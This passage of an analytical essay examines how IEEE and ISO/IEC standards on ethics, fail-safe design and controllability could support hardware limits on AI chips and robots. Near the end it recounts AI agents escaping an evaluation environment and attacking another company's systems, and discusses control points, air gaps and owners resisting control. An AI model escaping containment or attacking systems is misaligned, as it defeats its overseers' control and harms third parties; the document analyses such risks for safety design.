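Cutting the power also creates a danger, because a robot that goes limp halfway through a lift drops the resident. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to catch such conflicts at the design stage, by turning human values into requirements precise enough for a program to check against each other. The paper demonstrates the method on a network of medical sensors worn on the body.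 For the care robot, "when someone presses stop, cut the power" conflicts with "while holding a resident, keep supporting them". Spring-loaded brakes that close when the power is cut would satisfy both.

The finished hardware requirement could then be that pressing any stop button disconnects the drive motors through a circuit with no programmable parts, and that spring-loaded brakes hold the arms still until someone resets the robot by hand. A laboratory can test this by freezing the software, putting a weighted dummy in the robot's arms, pressing the button, and measuring how long the arms keep moving and how far they sink.

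IEEE 7000 contains no such test, so the company would also need product standards. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, and *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) points to ISO 13482 for the safety requirements of personal care robots. But *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) notes that ISO 13482 does not seem to address psychological and emotional safety, and that it excludes robots that are medical devices. A resident who lies awake because she doesn't know how to stop the robot may be in no physical danger. Asking IEEE 7000's questions can reveal her fear, which a test with a dummy can't detect.

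### The route from IEEE to ISO

In November 2022 ISO published the text of IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. According to the foreword of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software and systems engineering, adopted the standard through a "fast-track procedure". This procedure is available under ISO and IEEE's cooperation agreement for partner standards organisations, and it lets countries vote on a finished IEEE standard without first proposing a project and drafting the text themselves. The ISO edition keeps IEEE's text, copyright notice and list of participants, and adds a new cover and foreword.

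The ISO edition of IEEE 7000 appeared 14 months after IEEE's own. A standard for constrained AI chips could take the same route, with engineers writing it at IEEE and national bodies then voting on the finished document. This would avoid years of drafting among delegations that don't trust each other. The delegations would still vote, though, and countries that didn't help write the text may be more inclined to reject it. The choice of committee would also matter. IEEE 7000 went to SC 7, the software engineering committee, although SC 42 handles AI.

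### What the other IEEE documents add

IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to a product standard. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it describes measurable, testable levels of transparency that can be used to assess an existing system or specify a new one. The levels run from 0 to 5 and are set separately for five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires little more than good documentation, while a higher one requires the robot to explain, on request, why it just did something. Two assessors should be able to agree on whether a robot has that function. The levels measure only what people can find out about a robot, so one could reach the top level for every group without having a stop button.

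IEEE 7007 supplies ontologies for ethically driven robots and automation. An ontology formally defines concepts and the relations between them, which helps different teams or programs use terms such as "norm" and "ethical violation" consistently. A chip-level rule would instead need a vocabulary for describing what a cluster of accelerators is computing.

According to IEEE SA, the base P7999 standard will provide a framework for qualifying AI ethics overseers and certifying organisations that develop AI. P7999.1 covers the overseers and P7999.2 the organisations. IEEE approved the project in September 2024 and has not published any of the three documents.

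IEEE also runs a certification scheme, CertifAIEd, in which trained assessors judge AI systems against IEEE's ethics criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The certificate applies to a particular system, so it gives more information about a product than a certificate for a whole company would. Even so, IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* claims only that the mark demonstrates "the organization's effort" to give users a more trustworthy experience. IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, is the standard in the IEEE 7000 series that comes closest to a physical limit.

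### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation assesses its AI risks using a method it defines itself, decides how to treat them, and assesses how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It then monitors its performance, conducts internal audits and corrects problems.

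Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires a process for staff to report concerns. Another requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38, and it may add its own. It checks its chosen controls against the annex to see whether it has overlooked anything necessary, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included some controls and left out others.

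The annex's control most closely related to hardware covers system and computing resources. It requires the organisation to document the resources its AI system uses, which a firm does by recording which accelerators it runs and where. The control does not limit what those accelerators may do.

Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO, certify organisations. Their auditors first review an organisation's documents and then check whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year in between. National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs. Without such rules, a certifier could send an auditor who understood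 document control but had never examined a machine-learning system.

Even a well-qualified auditor does not test the product, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified firms from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. A chip maker may mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website but may not print the mark on the box.

### Two certified firms with different limits

Two hypothetical cloud companies, Alder and Birch, rent out AI chips, and both worry that a customer might train a dangerous model. Under its risk criteria, Alder considers this risk unacceptable unless a technical measure prevents it. Alder therefore uses chips with the kind of firmware licensing Petrie proposed, which slows the chips down when a customer's allowance runs out. Birch considers such training very unlikely. It forbids it in its contracts, and an employee reviews customers' usage once a month.

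An auditor visits both companies and finds that each has an AI policy signed by the chief executive, a risk assessment that follows the company's own method, an impact assessment, a statement of applicability and records of internal audits. Alder can also show its licence logs, and Birch can show its contracts and monthly reviews. Both companies get the certificate, even though a Birch customer could train a model for weeks before anyone noticed.

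The company with the weaker limit can even do better in the audit. If Birch's employee missed the reviews in March and April, the auditor will find the gap and demand a correction. But the auditor may never learn of it if a skilled attacker could defeat Alder's firmware lock in an afternoon, unless Alder skipped an attack test that its own procedures require.

The auditor could reasonably object to a risk assessment that ignored customers altogether, and Annex A has a heading on relations with suppliers and customers. But no control in the annex requires a limit that software cannot alter, so Birch does not have to explain why it has no such limit.

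### Two reports and a declaration

SC 42 has also published two informative Technical Reports on these subjects. ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) surveys trustworthiness in AI, including ways to build trust through transparency, explainability and controllability, as well as typical threats and engineering pitfalls. It covers hardware mainly as something that can fail or be attacked. Its scope excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness, which a buyer would need to compare two products.

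ISO/IEC TR 24368 (2022) gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns. It collects themes that recur in published AI principles. One is human control of technology, so the care robot's team could cite the report to defend their ranking. The report states that it does not advocate any particular set of values. A text that did would have had trouble winning approval from a committee of countries that disagree about privacy, the state and religion.

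In December 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement at an event in South Korea. As ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reports, it has four principles:

- standards should take account of social as well as technical matters;
- they should deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights interact;
- the community that writes and applies them should include many kinds of participants;
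- public and private organisations should work together to build countries' capacity for AI.

ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said that standards work must include human rights considerations "systematically". The declaration may make it easier to propose a standard with an ethical purpose, but it does not start work on one. A delegation can support all four principles and still vote against a particular limit on chips.

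### The objection that such standards certify paperwork

Critics complain that a firm can satisfy process standards by producing documents. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) argues that standards such as the IEEE 7000 series give high-level guidance but often lack enforceable controls that cover a system from data collection to daily use. Catapang proposes "gates" at each stage of an AI system's life. A metric gate, for example, blocks a model's release if the model misses a numerical threshold, regardless of its developers' stated values. He has specified how to evaluate the gates but has not yet reported results.

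The standard's scope supports part of this complaint. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. OECD's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design 7000-2021* (2026) likewise describes the standard's focus as process rather than technical implementation.

There is also little evidence that the process leads to better products. Winkler, who belonged to the IEEE 7000 working group, points out in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (2023) that nobody has developed the same software in parallel with and without such a framework and compared the results. Spiekermann and Winkler report that their method detects ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development does. But they helped to write the standard and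 ran the case studies themselves, and a harm detected during development may still remain in the finished product.

Defenders reply that nobody can fix the right values in advance for every product. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants responded in 2017 when a user said "I am so sad". The American one said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the Russian one said that nobody had said life was fun. A standard that prescribed compassion would have ruled out toughness, and the lists of principles that governments and companies publish mention neither. Their 2020 article gives a more serious example, in which a household robot that must always tell the truth tells an oppressive regime's police where a dissident is hiding.

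The process can also change a system's design as well as its documentation. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform, which tried the method, said it would change 80–85% of how one designs a system and he would use it again. The telemedicine start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were less willing to change course. The method therefore seems to work best before a company has committed to a business purpose, which is also when adding a circuit costs least.

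The defenders are right about which values a product should serve, but their reply is weaker on the mechanism. Care homes may disagree about whether residents or carers should make the final decision. But once a home has decided who may stop the robot, culture does not affect whether the stop button works while the software is frozen. A standard could specify how to test the button and leave the choice of who gets one to a process like IEEE 7000's.

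IEEE 7000 is harder to apply to AI chips. The process begins with a specific setting and specific stakeholders, and the maker of a general-purpose accelerator has neither. Its chips may end up in a hospital, an advertising company or a weapons laboratory. A concept of operations that covered every use would be too vague a basis for ranking anything. A data centre operator knows more about its customers and could apply the process more usefully, but it usually has to accept the hardware as supplied.

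### The four questions

| Question | IEEE 7000 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What object does it govern? | The process of designing a system | An organisation's management of AI |
| Does it set testable requirements? | For the process; each team sets the thresholds for its own product | For the management system; each organisation sets its own risk criteria |
| Does it assume an adversary? | Only if the team lists one as a threat | Only if the organisation's risk assessment includes one |
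| Does it reach the hardware? | Only if the team chooses a hardware control | It requires a record of computing resources, with no limit on them |

For AI chips, the most important question is who counts as an adversary, because the most likely attacker may be the chip's owner. Under both standards, the organisation identifies its own threats, so a developer that buys chips and applies ISO/IEC 42001 would have to list itself as an attacker. Few risk assessments do this, so an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, would have to add the owner.

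IEEE 7000 has a two-page annex called "Control over AI systems", a title close to the subject of hardware limits. The annex is informative, so a company can conform to the standard without following it.

Both standards leave room for a hardware constraint. It would be a control in IEEE 7000's Value Register, and a measure the company added itself in an ISO/IEC 42001 statement of applicability. At present, a company that wants to make such an entry has to invent the constraint and its test. If a product standard for constrained chips existed, Alder could cite it by number, and an auditor could ask for the laboratory's report instead of relying on Alder's description of its lock.

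## IEEE 7009, P7009.1 and P3395: fail-safe design, intervention and safeguards

A company that needs to cite a published requirement for a hardware limit might start with IEEE 7009-2024, the standard on fail-safe design. A fail-safe machine enters a safe state when part of it breaks. For example, a lift's brakes grip the rails when its cable goes slack. IEEE has also authorised an extension, P7009.1, on intervening when an autonomous system behaves abnormally, and a separate project, P3395, on safeguards for AI models. The "P" marks a project that has not yet produced a standard.

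### What IEEE 7009 covers

IEEE (2024) describes 7009 as a baseline of "specific methodologies and tools" for developing and using effective fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It took seven years to produce, runs to 45 pages and is free through the IEEE GET Program. Wallace, the working group's chair, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the evidence behind the standard. Because it sets requirements, a developer can claim to conform to it. The published scope mentions neither hardware nor software.

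How effective a mechanism has to be depends on the risk. A catalogue entry for IEEE 7009 lists one referenced document, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to cover safety in standards. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety and security terms, Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A pavement robot that brushes someone's ankle once a month may be tolerable, but one that rolls into traffic once in ten years is not. IEEE's index terms for 7009 fit this approach, as they include acceptable, unacceptable and residual risk, and "consideration of context".

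*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes fail-safe design from fault tolerance. A hazardous operation may run only while it has a permit, and a fail-safe system withdraws the permit when it can no longer guarantee protection. A fault-tolerant system has spare parts, or parts of different designs, so protection can continue after one fails.

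Petrie's embedded off-switch is a permit system of this kind, because each block stops its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. To be fail-safe, it would also have to stop the chip if the counter broke, since a stuck counter would otherwise let the chip run forever on one licence. A standard for constrained chips could adopt this requirement from fail-safe engineering almost unchanged. It would be easier to apply to a chip than to a moving machine, because switching off a chip is usually harmless unless something like a hospital system depends on it.

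### The scale that disappeared from the scope

In the 7009 project's authorisation, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), IEEE promised a way to measure, test and certify how safely a system fails, with grades "from weak to strong" and advice on improving systems that did badly. The scope published in 2024 omits this promise but keeps the sentences before and after it. StandICT.eu, a European catalogue of standards, lists 7009 as published but still prints the older scope, so a buyer relying on the catalogue would expect the standard to include grades.

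The published scope no longer requires the standard to include a common scale, though it may still contain tests for particular mechanisms. Without a common scale, a regulator cannot write "at least level 3" into a rule and expect two laboratories to agree on the result.

A common scale would have been hard to design because "strong" would have to mean the same thing in heavily and lightly regulated sectors. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), whose eight authors include Wallace and the working group's first chair, Danit Gal, presents a use case from each. The paper attributes failures to environmental stress, worn components and systems' inadequate models of their surroundings, and these causes need different tests.

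One way to test fail-safe mechanisms is to cause faults on purpose. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for the arm and then introduced faults, which monitoring software detected. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. A laboratory grading a fail-safe mechanism would therefore need to test the machine itself as well as a model of it.

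It would also need many trials. A robot that fails to stop safely 3% of the time when it loses its positioning signal would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 100 trials in a row (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). To be about 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand times, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A high grade would therefore require either a very long test or an argument from the design. Such an argument is easier to make for simple circuits, because an engineer can list nearly all the ways a relay can fail but cannot do the same for a neural network. Functional safety engineers already use safety integrity levels to grade how reliably a protective function must work.

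### A delivery robot loses its position fix

Suppose a delivery robot drives along pavements at 1.5 metres a second and uses satellites to find its position. Between tall buildings it loses the signal. It can then estimate its position from how far its wheels have turned, but the error grows by 2% of the distance travelled. With half a metre to spare on either side, the robot can rely on this estimate for 25 metres, or about 17 seconds, and should then stop.

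But if the robot is partway across a road, it should finish crossing before it stops. Over a 10-metre crossing, the error grows by only another 20 centimetres. To leave room for this, the developer could have the robot start looking for a place to stop after 15 metres without a fix.

Farrell and colleagues also describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where the right response is harder to carry out. Mines have no satellite signal, and an accident could at worst cause a fire or an explosion. A drone that switched off its motors would fall, so the developers worked on having it retrace its path and land after a failure. That requires working motors, sensors and software, which means the drone has to tolerate the first fault to fail safely.

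The delivery robot needs different mechanisms for different faults:

| What goes wrong | A mechanism that works | Does it have to be hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver loses the signal | The main program measures the distance since the last fix, finishes any crossing and stops | No; a relay that cut the motors immediately could strand the robot in the road |
| The main program freezes while the motors are running | A watchdog timer cuts the power if the program stops sending it regular pulses | It has to be independent of the main program; a simple circuit or a second small computer would do |
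| The receiver reports a false position | The program compares the position with the wheel readings and rejects a sudden 30-metre jump | No |
| The owner edits the program so that the robot keeps driving | A sealed limiter, connected directly to the receiver and the wheels, cuts the power after 25 metres without a fix | Yes, or the owner can edit the limiter too |

All four mechanisms fit the wording of 7009's scope if the developer can show they are effective. Software works at least as well as hardware when the signal is lost or the position is false, because the right response depends on where the robot is and what its other sensors detect. When the program freezes, some other component has to act. If the watchdog needs a pulse every tenth of a second, the robot travels about 15 centimetres before the power goes off, and then further while it brakes. A tester can check this by freezing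 the program and measuring how far the robot rolls.

Some industries go further and require separate hardware. For a robot that inspects nuclear plants, Farrell and colleagues describe a safety system that runs alongside the control system. The two systems must be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to be reliable. Farrell and colleagues present this as a requirement for that application, not for autonomous systems in general.

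The owner who edits the program is the closest parallel to the owner of an AI chip who wants to remove a limit. IEEE may have had such people in mind, since the project's authorisation refers to harm after an "intended or unintended malfunction". However, the search terms for 7009 cover harm, anomalies, failure and recovery, and none of them refers to security, attacks or tampering. According to Wallace, the evidence base now lists 505 sources, but the terms do not limit the group's literature searches, and a source's inclusion does not mean it influenced the standard. The missing terms therefore suggest that 7009 is mainly concerned with machines that break by themselves, though they don't prove that it ignores sabotage.

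### P7009.1: intervening while the system runs

P7009.1 concerns systems already in use, rather than the design of fail-safe mechanisms covered by 7009. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, P7009.1 will define capabilities that help people intervene when an autonomous system shows "anomalous behavior". They would form part of a safety management system, an organisation's arrangements for finding and controlling hazards.

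This extends 7009 to problems in which nothing has broken. Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots, and several start cutting through a playground because their route-planning software has learned that it's quicker. The receivers, wheels and watchdogs all work, so no fail-safe mechanism activates. Someone at the company has to notice the pattern, stop the robots, find the cause and decide when they may start again. The *7009X Evidence Base* (2024) now supports the extension as well as the original standard, and the new search terms suit this kind of work, including near misses, root-cause analysis and learning from incidents.

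The company could stop the robots by radio, but only if they receive the command and their software carries it out. Alternatively, the company could give each robot a permit that expires after a minute and fit a circuit that cuts the power if no renewal arrives. A robot could then travel at most 90 metres after its last renewal, even if its software ignored every command. Offline licensing for AI chips uses the same principle over a longer period. The project's scope would allow such a circuit but does not require one, so a radio command or an employee with a key could also count as the intervention.

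IEEE approved the P7009.1 project on 12 November 2024 and still listed it as active in January 2026. In June 2026, IEEE's web page for 7009 listed no active projects for the working group responsible for both documents, but Farrell and colleagues cited P7009.1 as forthcoming that month. Farrell and Luckcuck helped write the 2021 paper about 7009, so they are probably well informed. The web page is probably incomplete, although IEEE may have ended the project in the first half of 2026. If the project is still active, the group has until late 2028 to finish before it needs an extension.

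### P3395: safeguards for AI models

P3395, IEEE's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, is the only one of the three whose scope names the dangers that motivate many proposals for hardware limits. It lists "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". The standard will define terms, describe potential applications only broadly, and set out a strategy for reducing risks from the behaviour of AI models.

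These four risks don't all need the same kind of safeguard. A developer can train a model to refuse malicious requests, but that doesn't slow a race between developers. Slowing a race might require limits that rivals can verify, and providing them is one of the main purposes of flexHEG. Hardware would therefore be a natural subject for P3395.

Members of the working group have written white papers to inform the standard. In *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I*, Cortês, Liddle and colleagues (2024) identify areas that AI standards should address, including accountability, privacy, data rights and misuse. They focus particularly on the stability of global infrastructure, citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a single software update caused disruption worldwide. They warn that tightly connected AI components could make society too dependent on cloud computing.

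A faulty update to hardware limits could cause the same kind of failure as CrowdStrike's. If every AI chip had to install the same new rule, a mistake in that rule could stop all of them. Requiring five governments to sign the rule would not help if all five missed the mistake. A standard could require each update to go to a small share of chips first, with a waiting period before the rest install it, but this would also delay urgent security fixes.

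The third part of *AI Horizon Scanning* (Tambouratzis, Cortês and Liddle, 2024) covers hardware mainly as business news, discussing Nvidia's market value, competing chips from Google and Amazon, and the power stations that data centres will need. It comes closest to hardware limits when it mentions that Nvidia's latest chips have self-test and security features, and adds that how well these work "remains to be disclosed". Anyone planning to add licences to existing chips would first need to know how well those features work.

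They also worry that AI's dependence on a single dominant company at each of several stages (Nvidia for chip design, TSMC for advanced manufacturing and ASML for lithography equipment) puts supply at risk. This concentration could also make a hardware constraint easier to introduce, since only a few companies would have to adopt it. They warn that a standard requiring extensive documentation would favour big companies, which can assign more staff to it. Expensive tamper tests could similarly disadvantage small chip makers.

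The third paper carries a notice that it is not a consensus document and does not represent IEEE's position. IEEE authorised P3395 in September 2023, and in April 2026 its project page still listed P3395 as active and mentioned no draft. The authorisation expires in 2027 unless IEEE extends it.

In February 2026 IEEE approved P3953, a project that will specify "architectural layers for targeted intervention and control" in large language models. Such layers can consist entirely of software, although the scope sounds closer to a hardware standard than those of the earlier projects. It also excludes users who deliberately use a model for crimes such as cyberattacks.

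### Would any of them have required a physical barrier?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the company's evaluation environment and attacked another company's systems. One possible physical barrier would have been an air gap, meaning that the computers running the evaluation had no outside network connection.

Only 7009 was a finished standard at the time, and OpenAI had no general obligation to follow it. The standard's scope is not limited to robots, so a developer could apply it to AI agents. The developer would then have to treat the failure of the test environment as a hazard. If it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, it would need a fail-safe mechanism, such as one that cuts the network connection when monitoring stops. Either a physical switch or a firewall (software that blocks forbidden traffic) could do this, and the published scope does not require the switch.

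The risk assessment is also harder than for the delivery robot. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* points out that safety engineering deals mainly with hazards, faults and foreseeable misuse, not with an opponent that adapts. Suppose a test environment has two barriers and each fails once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one escape over 5,000 attempts is about 39%. The chance would be higher if agents learned from each failed attempt. An assessor who used failure rates measured on worn-out components could easily conclude that software barriers were enough.

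P7009.1 would have fitted the incident better in one respect, because unusual network traffic is the kind of anomaly that should prompt intervention. But intervention begins after the behaviour has started, and agents can do damage before anyone notices. If the standard had been in force, OpenAI could have met its scope as written with good monitoring and a reliable way to shut the agents down, without isolating them in advance.

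P3395 covers "rogue AI's", so it includes agents that escape human control. Its scope statement calls for a general strategy for reducing risk but does not indicate that the strategy will include isolation.

A standard that did require a physical barrier could prohibit any network connection between the computers running a hazardous evaluation and outside systems, and allow results to leave only on storage media that a person has checked. An inspector could test this by tracing the cables and looking for wireless equipment. The main difficulty would be cost, because a large model runs on expensive accelerators that a developer normally shares among many jobs. The developer would have to set some aside and copy the model, the test software and any necessary websites onto the isolated machines. A flexHEG interlock could be a compromise, because the accelerators could stay in the shared data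 centre while only approved chips could read their traffic.

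## ISO/IEC TS 8200: keeping an AI system controllable

In April 2024, SC 42 published ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, which covers how an outsider can intervene in a working AI system. IEEE's unfinished P7009.1 is on a similar subject. TS 8200 applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. Its most useful part for hardware limits is its vocabulary, which extends to physical switches.

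### States, controllers and control points

TS 8200 describes a system through its states, meaning the stages of its operation, and the transitions between them. A lift, for example, may be moving, standing with its doors open, or out of service. Because a system's internal values can vary continuously, designers have to decide which conditions to treat as separate states. ISO/IEC recommends that each state matter to the system's purpose, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations.

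A safe state neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain one. A system can fail at its task and still be in a safe state, as in ISO/IEC's example of an AI system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The definition doesn't specify whose unwanted consequences count, so the applicant might consider that state unsafe.

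The controller is an authorised human or "another external agent", such as a program or a separate device, but not the AI system itself. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. FlexHEG similarly divides the work between the accelerator and the guarantee processor.

A controller acts through control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point can be a software function, a subsystem that receives signals, or a physical facility such as a switch. The span of control is the set of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose.

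Engagement means taking over control points, and disengagement means releasing them. Together they form a transfer of control, which changes who can act on the system without itself acting on it, just as a lift keeps moving when a night-shift engineer takes over the keys to its machine room.

To be controllable, a system must show its state well enough for the controller to do the job, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out feasible instructions.

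### An accelerator cluster with three states

An invented cluster of 1,000 AI chips shows how these terms fit together. When the cluster is running, every chip works at full speed. When it is throttled, every chip works at 1% of full speed, as in RAND's licensing scheme. When it is halted, no chip computes. Three parties hold the control points:

| Transition | What causes it | Control point | Who holds it |
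|---|---|---|---|
| Running to throttled | A chip's allowance reaches zero | Licence input on each chip (receives signals) | Licensing authority |
| Throttled to running | A valid licence arrives | Licence input on each chip | Licensing authority |
| Running or throttled to halted | Someone gives the shutdown command | Management program (software function) | The owner's operations team |
| Running or throttled to halted | Someone opens the main switch | Power switch (physical facility) | The site's safety engineer |
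| Halted to throttled | The power returns, and each chip starts with no allowance | Management program or power switch | Whoever halted the cluster |

The span of control depends on the purpose. The power switch alone is enough in a fire, but enforcing the licence requires all 1,000 licence inputs to work, because a chip with a broken input could keep running.

ISO/IEC distinguishes between necessary and sufficient conditions for a transition. A valid licence is necessary for the cluster to run but not sufficient, because someone also has to supply power and start a job. An empty allowance should be sufficient to throttle a chip. If throttling also depended on the owner's management program, the owner could edit the program to prevent throttling, and the limit would no longer be hardware-enforced.

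The three states don't cover the period when only some of the chips are throttled. If each licence lasts 12 hours at full speed and renewals are evenly staggered, an authority that stops renewing at 9:00 will have throttled half the chips by 15:00 and the last one by 21:00. At 15:00 the cluster can still do as much work on small, separate jobs as 505 unrestricted chips. A single training run that needs all the chips to keep pace will slow down much earlier, because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. The designers should therefore add a "partly throttled" state and class it as unsafe.

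They could have predicted that state, but others are harder to foresee. ISO/IEC warns that a deep learning system can always have unidentified states, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance.

A transition can also take time. ISO/IEC divides it into launching, when the system starts the internal operations it needs, and adaptation, when it adjusts to the effects on its surroundings. For example, when a system moves from training a model to saving it, launching includes allocating disk space and writing the model to it. The cluster could likewise save a half-trained model before halting. A licence rule would need to limit the time allowed for this, or an owner could delay the halt for a week by claiming that the save was still running.

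If a transition fails, ISO/IEC says, a reset or similar operation can return the system to its original state, where it can stay or try the transition again. This approach suits many machines but would undermine a licence check. If the cluster returned to running whenever throttling failed, an owner who could make throttling fail would never need another licence. A chip standard would have to require that a failed attempt to throttle a chip leave it throttled or halted.

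### When a handover fails halfway

Suppose that a national regulator wants to hand over its role as licensing authority to an international body. Each chip checks licences against the regulator's public key and has to replace it with the new body's key. The network fails after 600 chips have switched. The new body then controls 600 licence inputs and the regulator controls the other 400, so neither has the full span of control, and the new body needs the regulator's help to throttle the cluster.

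The order of the steps also matters. If the chips delete the old key before they receive the new one, any chip that loses its connection in between has no controller and throttles when its allowance runs out. This keeps the limit in force but may interrupt legitimate work. If the chips accept the new key before deleting the old one, the work continues, but until the old key is deleted either body can license a chip, so both have to refuse before it stops.

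Two definitions in TS 8200 point to a better procedure. An atomic operation either happens completely or doesn't happen at all. A transaction is a group of related operations that has this property along with consistency, isolation and durability. One chip can replace its key in an atomic operation. For the whole cluster, each chip could store the new key without using it and send a confirmation. Once all 1,000 had confirmed, the regulator would send the order to switch. That order could also fail to reach some chips, but they would already have the new key, so the regulator would only need to resend the order.

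Going back to the old key after a failed handover would be risky, because an owner who had stolen that key could unplug a network cable during the handover and make the chips accept the stolen key again. Petrie's proposal requires chips to block a return to older firmware versions, which closes a similar loophole.

TS 8200 treats the cost of control and the cost of transferring control separately. The cost of control includes time, space, energy, materials and effects outside the system. For the example cluster, the cost of throttling for six hours would be 5,940 of its 6,000 chip-hours, plus any harm to customers who depend on it. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects are irreversible, as they could be if one of those customers were a hospital.

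Transferring control takes staff time from the two bodies and may interrupt the cluster. The transfer could take minutes over a network, or a day if someone has to carry the new key into a sealed building. According to ISO/IEC, a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. But a transfer that is easy for the regulator may also be easy for a thief. Requiring signatures from five of seven governments protects against theft partly by making a transfer slower and more expensive.

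### Writing a licence check in these terms

A committee could use this vocabulary to write a short specification for a licence check:

1. The licence input on each chip is a control point, and its controller is the licensing authority.
2. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip changes from running to throttled within one second, whatever the owner's software does.
3. A chip that fails to complete this transition halts.
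4. A transfer of control requires a valid signature from the current controller and a confirmation from every chip.

A laboratory could test the second rule by freezing the software, letting a licence run out and timing the change. TS 8200 supplies the terms, but the committee would have to choose the one-second limit and the halt after a failure.

Offline licensing fits less well with the condition that a system must show its state to its controller. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, a chip sends a random number when it needs a licence. The authority learns from this that the chip is on and requesting permission to compute, but little else. ISO/IEC TS 8200 lists three ways to observe a system: request values from it, receive signals that it sends, or watch its physical behaviour. The authority could therefore require usage figures with every request, or install a power meter. If each chip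 draws a kilowatt at full load, a cluster of about 1,000 chips uses about a megawatt when running, and should use much less when throttled.

The specification should also say which standard's definition of controllability it uses, because ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the term differently. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) describes it as a driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time, rated from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable). These definitions assume an attentive driver, so they don't directly fit highly automated vehicles and would fit a chip in a data centre even less well.

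### Requirements, levels and tests

The free previews of TS 8200 stop near the start of clause 6, which describes the characteristics of controllability. The public can read only the headings and a few introductory remarks on the requirements, the controllability levels and the tests. ISO/IEC sells the full 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs.

The headings list general requirements for AI systems and additional ones for systems that keep learning while in use. The section on controllability levels follows, but its heading doesn't show how many levels there are or how they differ. According to the introduction, systems range from no external control to direct control, but it doesn't divide that range into levels. A regulator who wants to require a certain level for AI chips would have to buy the document to find out whether its levels suit that purpose.

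Clause 9 covers verification, which normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it meets its users' needs. Verification includes functional and non-functional testing. For the cluster, a functional test could withhold all the licences and check that every chip throttles, and a non-functional test could measure how long the chips take to throttle when the network is busy. The clause also covers retrospective validation, and two annexes give examples of how to document the results.

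The freely available clauses contain recommendations and don't use "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO and IEC documents. For example, they say that designers should identify the target states of a transition and test whether the system reaches them. The introduction calls the document primarily "guidance". The original ISO/IEC proposal said that designers should consider the exact points where control has to be transferable, but the published introduction says only that they can. The softer wording may be just an editorial change, and clause 7 may be stricter.

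### An owner who resists control

ISO/IEC TS 8200 addresses uncertainty more than resistance. It warns that the AI system or the controller may be uncertain during a transfer of control, as when an engineer thinks a colleague still has the controls. But an owner who wants to keep an unlicensed cluster running may know what the authority wants and be trying to prevent it.

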